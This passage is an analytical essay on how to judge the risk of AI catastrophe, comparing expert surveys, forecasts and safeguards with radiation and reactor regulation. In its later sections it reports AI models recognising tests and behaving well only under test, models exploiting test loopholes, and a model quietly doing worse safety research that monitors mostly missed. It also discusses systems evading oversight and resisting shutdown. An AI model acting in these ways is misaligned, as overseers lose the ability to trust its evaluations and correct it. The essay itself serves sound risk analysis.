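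| Source of risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI systems pursuing the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or countries | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are averages across the panel, not medians, so a few very worried experts can raise them. Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks averaged 10% or more. With safeguards, all 24 still averaged 5% or more.

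The Delphi estimates are far higher than those from the tournament, but much of the gap comes from the Delphi definition, which has a financial threshold of $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina cost more than that, and the United States recovered. A million deaths would cost $9 trillion, 90 times the threshold, at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's value of $9 million per life. Saeri and colleagues note that tournament forecasters put the probability of a disaster killing at least 800 million people by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The Delphi figures are therefore evidence that experts expect very costly failures, but weak evidence about irreversible ones.

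Readers also cannot add the figures together. If the 24 risks were independent, the panel's averages would imply a more than 90% chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030. If all 24 risks came from the same few events, the chance could be as low as 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues expect the risks to be correlated, and they did not ask for a combined figure.

Some people who work on AI became more alarmed during 2026. In September, an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). A survey reported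 in November found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, though people could favour this for reasons other than a fear of extinction (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026).

### Who answers, and what they are asked

Critics have objected to the 2023 survey's wording and sample. Only about 14% of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believed in the danger. The survey's leader replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had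 led people to underestimate how robust the method was.

The choice of sample can change the result. When researchers asked the audience at a public event at Harvard a slightly altered version of the extinction question, the median answer fell between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the figure for AI researchers. People who choose to attend an event about human extinction are probably more worried than most, and AI had also advanced in the two years between the surveys.

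Experts have also misjudged the pace of their own field. In the survey's 2016 edition, researchers' median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2061. By 2023 it was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). That review recommends surveying the same panel repeatedly, which would show whether individuals change their minds or different people are answering.

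Despite these problems, the surveys show that many people who know the technology well regard an AI catastrophe as possible. That is enough to meet Gardiner's condition that a threat be realistic, but a regulator could not use the surveys to determine whether the chance of extinction is closer to 0.4% or to 10%.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

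One way to estimate the probability of extinction by AI is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. But nothing similar has happened, and they do not believe that the industrial revolution or animal extinctions can show how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligent system. Another way is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory, but nobody has one for technological progress and its governance. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

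Narayanan and Kapoor show why a good track record, normally a reason to trust someone's judgement, helps so little with rare events. If one forecaster always gives the true probability and another does the same but never goes below 1%, the second exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet an examiner would need about 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to show with 95% confidence that the first is better.

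They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Common scoring rules punish a forecaster severely for calling something impossible if it then happens, and hardly at all for exaggerating a tiny risk. (For extinction, of course, nobody would be left to impose the penalty.)

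Tokson replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that governments already act on other threats without precise probabilities. A reader who commented on the essay raised a sharper objection. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but the reader asked how they can be confident about what would raise that risk if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader thought governments should also check that their policies would be adequate if the risk were high.

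Their reason for treating the two errors differently is the standard of justification that Tokson disputed. That standard puts the burden of proof on advocates of restriction, but it does not make the risk smaller.

How much the unreliability matters depends on how much the policy costs. In the error-cost example, a $10 billion safeguard was worth adopting if the chance of danger was above about 0.1%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are both higher than that, so the two groups could support the safeguard despite their disagreement. If it cost $100 billion, the threshold would be 1.1%, and only the AI experts' estimate would justify it. This comparison is rough, because the forecasters were considering extinction and the example concerned ten million deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against expensive measures, such as a long pause,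 and much weaker against cheap ones.

### Two kinds of extrapolation

Critics of radiation rules and critics of AI forecasts both complain that experts have extrapolated beyond their data. But radiation rules extrapolate from high doses down to low ones, while AI forecasts extrapolate from current systems up to more capable ones.

LNT extrapolates from cancers observed at higher doses to the same kind of harm at lower doses. A person who receives no extra dose has no extra risk, so LNT fills a gap between two known points, and INWORKS has narrowed that gap with data from workers. Even if the true relationship is not a straight line, the error is limited. As long as a larger dose never does less harm than a smaller one, the added risk of fatal cancer at any dose below 100 mSv cannot exceed the added risk at 100 mSv, which is about 0.5% using the ICRP's slope.

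People who forecast an AI catastrophe extrapolate from the behaviour of existing systems to more capable systems and a kind of harm that nobody has seen, so they have no data at the far end of the extrapolation.

Extrapolating from small events to large ones is sometimes possible. Narayanan and Kapoor give asteroids as an exception to their own argument. Physics connects the small events to the large ones, so astronomers can infer how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Researchers can also use data from nuclear tests to help work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

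Nobody knows how the frequency of smaller AI accidents relates to the frequency of catastrophes, and a small error in a guess could greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose analysts knew exactly how often AI accidents killed at least 100 people, and assumed that the chance of a larger toll fell as a power of its size. With an exponent of 1, one in 80 million of those accidents would kill eight billion people; with an exponent of 1.2, one in three billion would. An error of 0.2 in the exponent therefore changes the estimate almost fortyfold, whereas doubling the LNT slope only doubles the predicted deaths. The calculation also assumes that the same pattern holds for the largest accidents, which may not be true of a permanent loss of control.

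A person can accept LNT and distrust every published probability of an AI catastrophe without contradiction. But distrusting a forecast is not a reason to feel safe when nothing limits how far the true risk could exceed it.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way of estimating such risks with less guesswork. They think analysts cannot even list everything that might go wrong, let alone assign probabilities to it. They sort possible disasters into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". They aim to move disasters out of the last group by imagining them in detail.

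They take as their model an exercise that the US government runs for insurers. In one scenario, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and a large quantity of radioactive caesium explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The wind carries the caesium about ten kilometres to the north-east. Insurers must estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack has ever happened, but the scenario is detailed enough for them to make an estimate.

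Carpenter and colleagues would extend the exercise to AI and repeat it in rounds:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a disaster, including who does what and in which order.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such a disaster would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. The agency combines these estimates with data on disasters that have occurred, publishes the result and writes a new story.

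In one of their own stories, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and spread it through New York subway cars carrying 5,000 people.

In their model, the expected yearly loss from a type of disaster is its frequency multiplied by its average damage. An analyst who relies on past events will still anticipate some imagined disasters informally, but will miss the rest:

**shortfall = (1 − share anticipated) × yearly frequency × average damage**

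Suppose AI accidents of familiar kinds cost $100 million a year, and underwriters think an imagined attack has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The attack adds $500 million to the expected yearly loss, for a total of $600 million. An analyst who anticipates only a fifth of that added risk would put the total at $200 million, a shortfall of $400 million.

The method could also calm exaggerated fears. A frightening story tends to seem more likely than it is, and a regulator who takes it at face value might ban a useful technology. Carpenter and colleagues therefore separate the storytellers from the underwriters, who can read about the end of the world and still assign it a very low frequency. If the underwriters in the example lower the estimated chance of the attack to 1 in 10,000, its expected cost falls to $50 million a year. This works only if the underwriters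 are less afraid than the storytellers, and are right to be. If they share the storytellers' fears, putting a number on those fears will only make them look more credible.

The method's main weakness is that nobody can check an underwriter's estimate of a disaster that never happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor's point about track records applies to underwriters too. The basic model assumes that underwriters' errors cancel out on average, that the average damage is finite, and that disasters arrive independently. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a newly discovered weakness could set off a series of attacks. Terrorists might also learn from the published stories, and a misaligned AI system might choose a harm that people had not imagined. A story set at one street corner at one hour has practically no chance of coming true as written, so underwriters must also decide what wider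 class of events it represents.

Even so, a good story can be more useful than a probability because it shows which step the disaster depended on and who could have prevented it. In the subway example, a developer might detect the terrorist's request and alert the authorities, who could watch the laboratories that hold the necessary materials. A regulator can assess that precaution without knowing whether the chance of the attack is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Carpenter and colleagues have not yet shown that the method improves forecasts, and they say the best test is to try it.

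### Whether people could recover, and whether they would be warned

Evidence that a disaster is likely doesn't show that it would be irreversible. An AI-assisted cyberattack that cost $100 billion would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study, but companies and governments could repair most of the damage. People could reverse a lasting loss of control only if they could still switch the systems off, change them or manage without them. Extinction is irreversible by definition. Some decisions about AI, such as publishing a model's weights, are already impossible to take back, but this doesn't show that the consequences would be catastrophic.

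The broadest review of the evidence on loss of control is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), published in February. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The report concluded that people could lose control if AI systems became able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is. AI Governance Tracker's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, adds that systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a full loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas. Developers have released considerably more capable models since then, so the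 finding that systems lacked those abilities is now less reliable than the finding that they were improving.

Tests are supposed to provide the warning, but models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and some find loopholes in the tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models without ever raising a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1%. But if half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognise the test and behave well, the chance falls only to about 6%, and the regulator cannot tell from the pass which case applies.

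Developers have also reported this kind of worrying behaviour outside formal tests. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff noticed the behaviour before it did serious harm, but the company's monitors, which were built to detect such problems, mostly missed it, and the company did not find the exact cause. The case gives some support both to people who expect warnings to arrive in time and to people who expect them to come too late. It does not show how often such behaviour would go undetected in more capable models.

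Governments also take time to respond to a warning. Bengio and colleagues describe what Dear Hueman's *International AI Safety Report 2026 capabilities outpacing safeguards* calls an "evidence dilemma". By the time researchers have gathered and assessed evidence about a risk, the technology has moved on. Evidence about radiation also arrives slowly, but a given dose does the same damage today as it did in 1950.

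### The argument that institutions set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor give a different reason to expect enough time. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani set out the outlook of their new research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

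They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to overcome such obstacles easily and people who want to protect existing institutions from change. They also think most discussion of safety focuses too much on the models. Because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available, they want a broad set of defences, and call society's resilience "the most neglected component today".

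If they are right, the case for extra caution is weaker, because slow adoption gives people time to notice problems and a resilient society can recover from more of them. Their position fits the everyday harms of AI well. For example, a hospital that takes five years to adopt a diagnostic tool can use that time to find the tool's faults.

The argument fits deliberate misuse less well. A hospital's caution slows its own use of AI, but it doesn't slow a criminal who wants to attack the hospital. It also wouldn't slow an AI system that acted against its developer's wishes. Resilience still helps against the criminal, because a hospital with working backups loses less, but it would help little against a disaster that left nobody able to rebuild.

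In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan also limits his view of AI as a normal technology, saying that it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate AI research. He and his colleagues take that prospect seriously enough to test for it. In their first trials, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, and the team plans to repeat the trials with better models. They see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. The trials could provide early warning that surveys cannot, but only if governments decide in advance how they would respond to a positive result.

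The 2025 essay behind this outlook, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is meant to describe the median outcome, without probabilities. A person could accept that description completely and still believe in a 5% chance of extinction, because a median gives no information about the worst twentieth of outcomes, which are the ones that worry advocates of caution.

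### Whether safeguards reduce the risk

In the threshold formula, a safeguard that does not work has no value, however great the danger. Nobody has measured how much any AI safeguard reduces the chance of a catastrophe. No such catastrophe has occurred, so researchers cannot compare how often one happens with and without the safeguard.

The Delphi panel came closest to estimating the benefit of safeguards. Its members thought pragmatic safeguards would reduce the largest risks by roughly half. For dangerous capabilities, they expected a reduction of about ten percentage points. That reduction would be worth about $10 billion over five years if the catastrophe were a $100 billion loss, or about $900 billion if it were a million deaths. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately did not specify the safeguards, so each expert may have imagined a different set. The figures therefore show that experts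 are hopeful about safeguards in general, but not which safeguards would work.

Researchers can measure smaller things, such as how often a model gives a dangerous answer or how easily an attacker can get past its controls. Bengio and colleagues found that current techniques reduce failures, but that no combination of them eliminates failures or makes them rare enough for high-stakes uses. In some tests, sophisticated attackers needed relatively few attempts to get past a model's protections. Twelve leading companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which Bengio and colleagues regarded as a starting point rather than a solution. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the overall conclusion was that safety practices could not keep up with the technology.

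A lower failure rate in tests may also do less to prevent a catastrophe than it seems. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests. It will almost certainly stop an ordinary user who makes one by accident. But a determined attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The filter would have to block 99.99% of dangerous requests to reduce that chance to 1%. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from each failure and a developer can suspend a suspicious account. Still, the example shows why a safeguard can work well against diffuse harm and poorly against a catastrophe.

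AI regulators are in roughly the position of nuclear regulators before 1975, when nobody could calculate how likely a severe accident was. Nuclear regulators at least understood the physics of the reactor, and engineers could test a pump or a valve separately, whereas AI developers cannot yet take a model apart and estimate how often each piece will fail. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer safeguards with other benefits, such as secure software and better-prepared hospitals, and to fund research on which of the others work rather than assume that none do.

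The table compares how far the evidence supports each of the four claims for low-dose radiation, reactor accidents and advanced AI.

| Claim | Low-dose radiation | Reactor accidents | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is credible | No. Dose limits and health studies put an upper bound on the harm. | Yes, on a regional scale. Five well-known core-damage accidents have happened. | Yes, but median estimates of extinction run from below 1% to 5%, and nobody can check them. |
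| Nobody could undo it | Partly. A fatal cancer is permanent, but regulators can tighten a limit. | Partly. Deaths are permanent and land can stay contaminated for decades, but the rest of society survives. | Yes for extinction or a permanent loss of control. No for most costly failures. |
| Warnings may come too late | Partly. Cancers take decades to appear, but the harm builds up slowly. | Partly. Faulty parts and minor accidents give warning, but a tsunami may not. | Unknown. People have caught some problems early, but models can recognise tests and monitors miss things. |
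| Safeguards would reduce the risk | Yes, if LNT is right. Operators can measure the dose they avoid. | Yes. Engineers can test components and model their failures, though the calculated frequencies may be too optimistic. | Unproven. Some safeguards reduce failures in tests, but nobody has measured their effect on catastrophe. |
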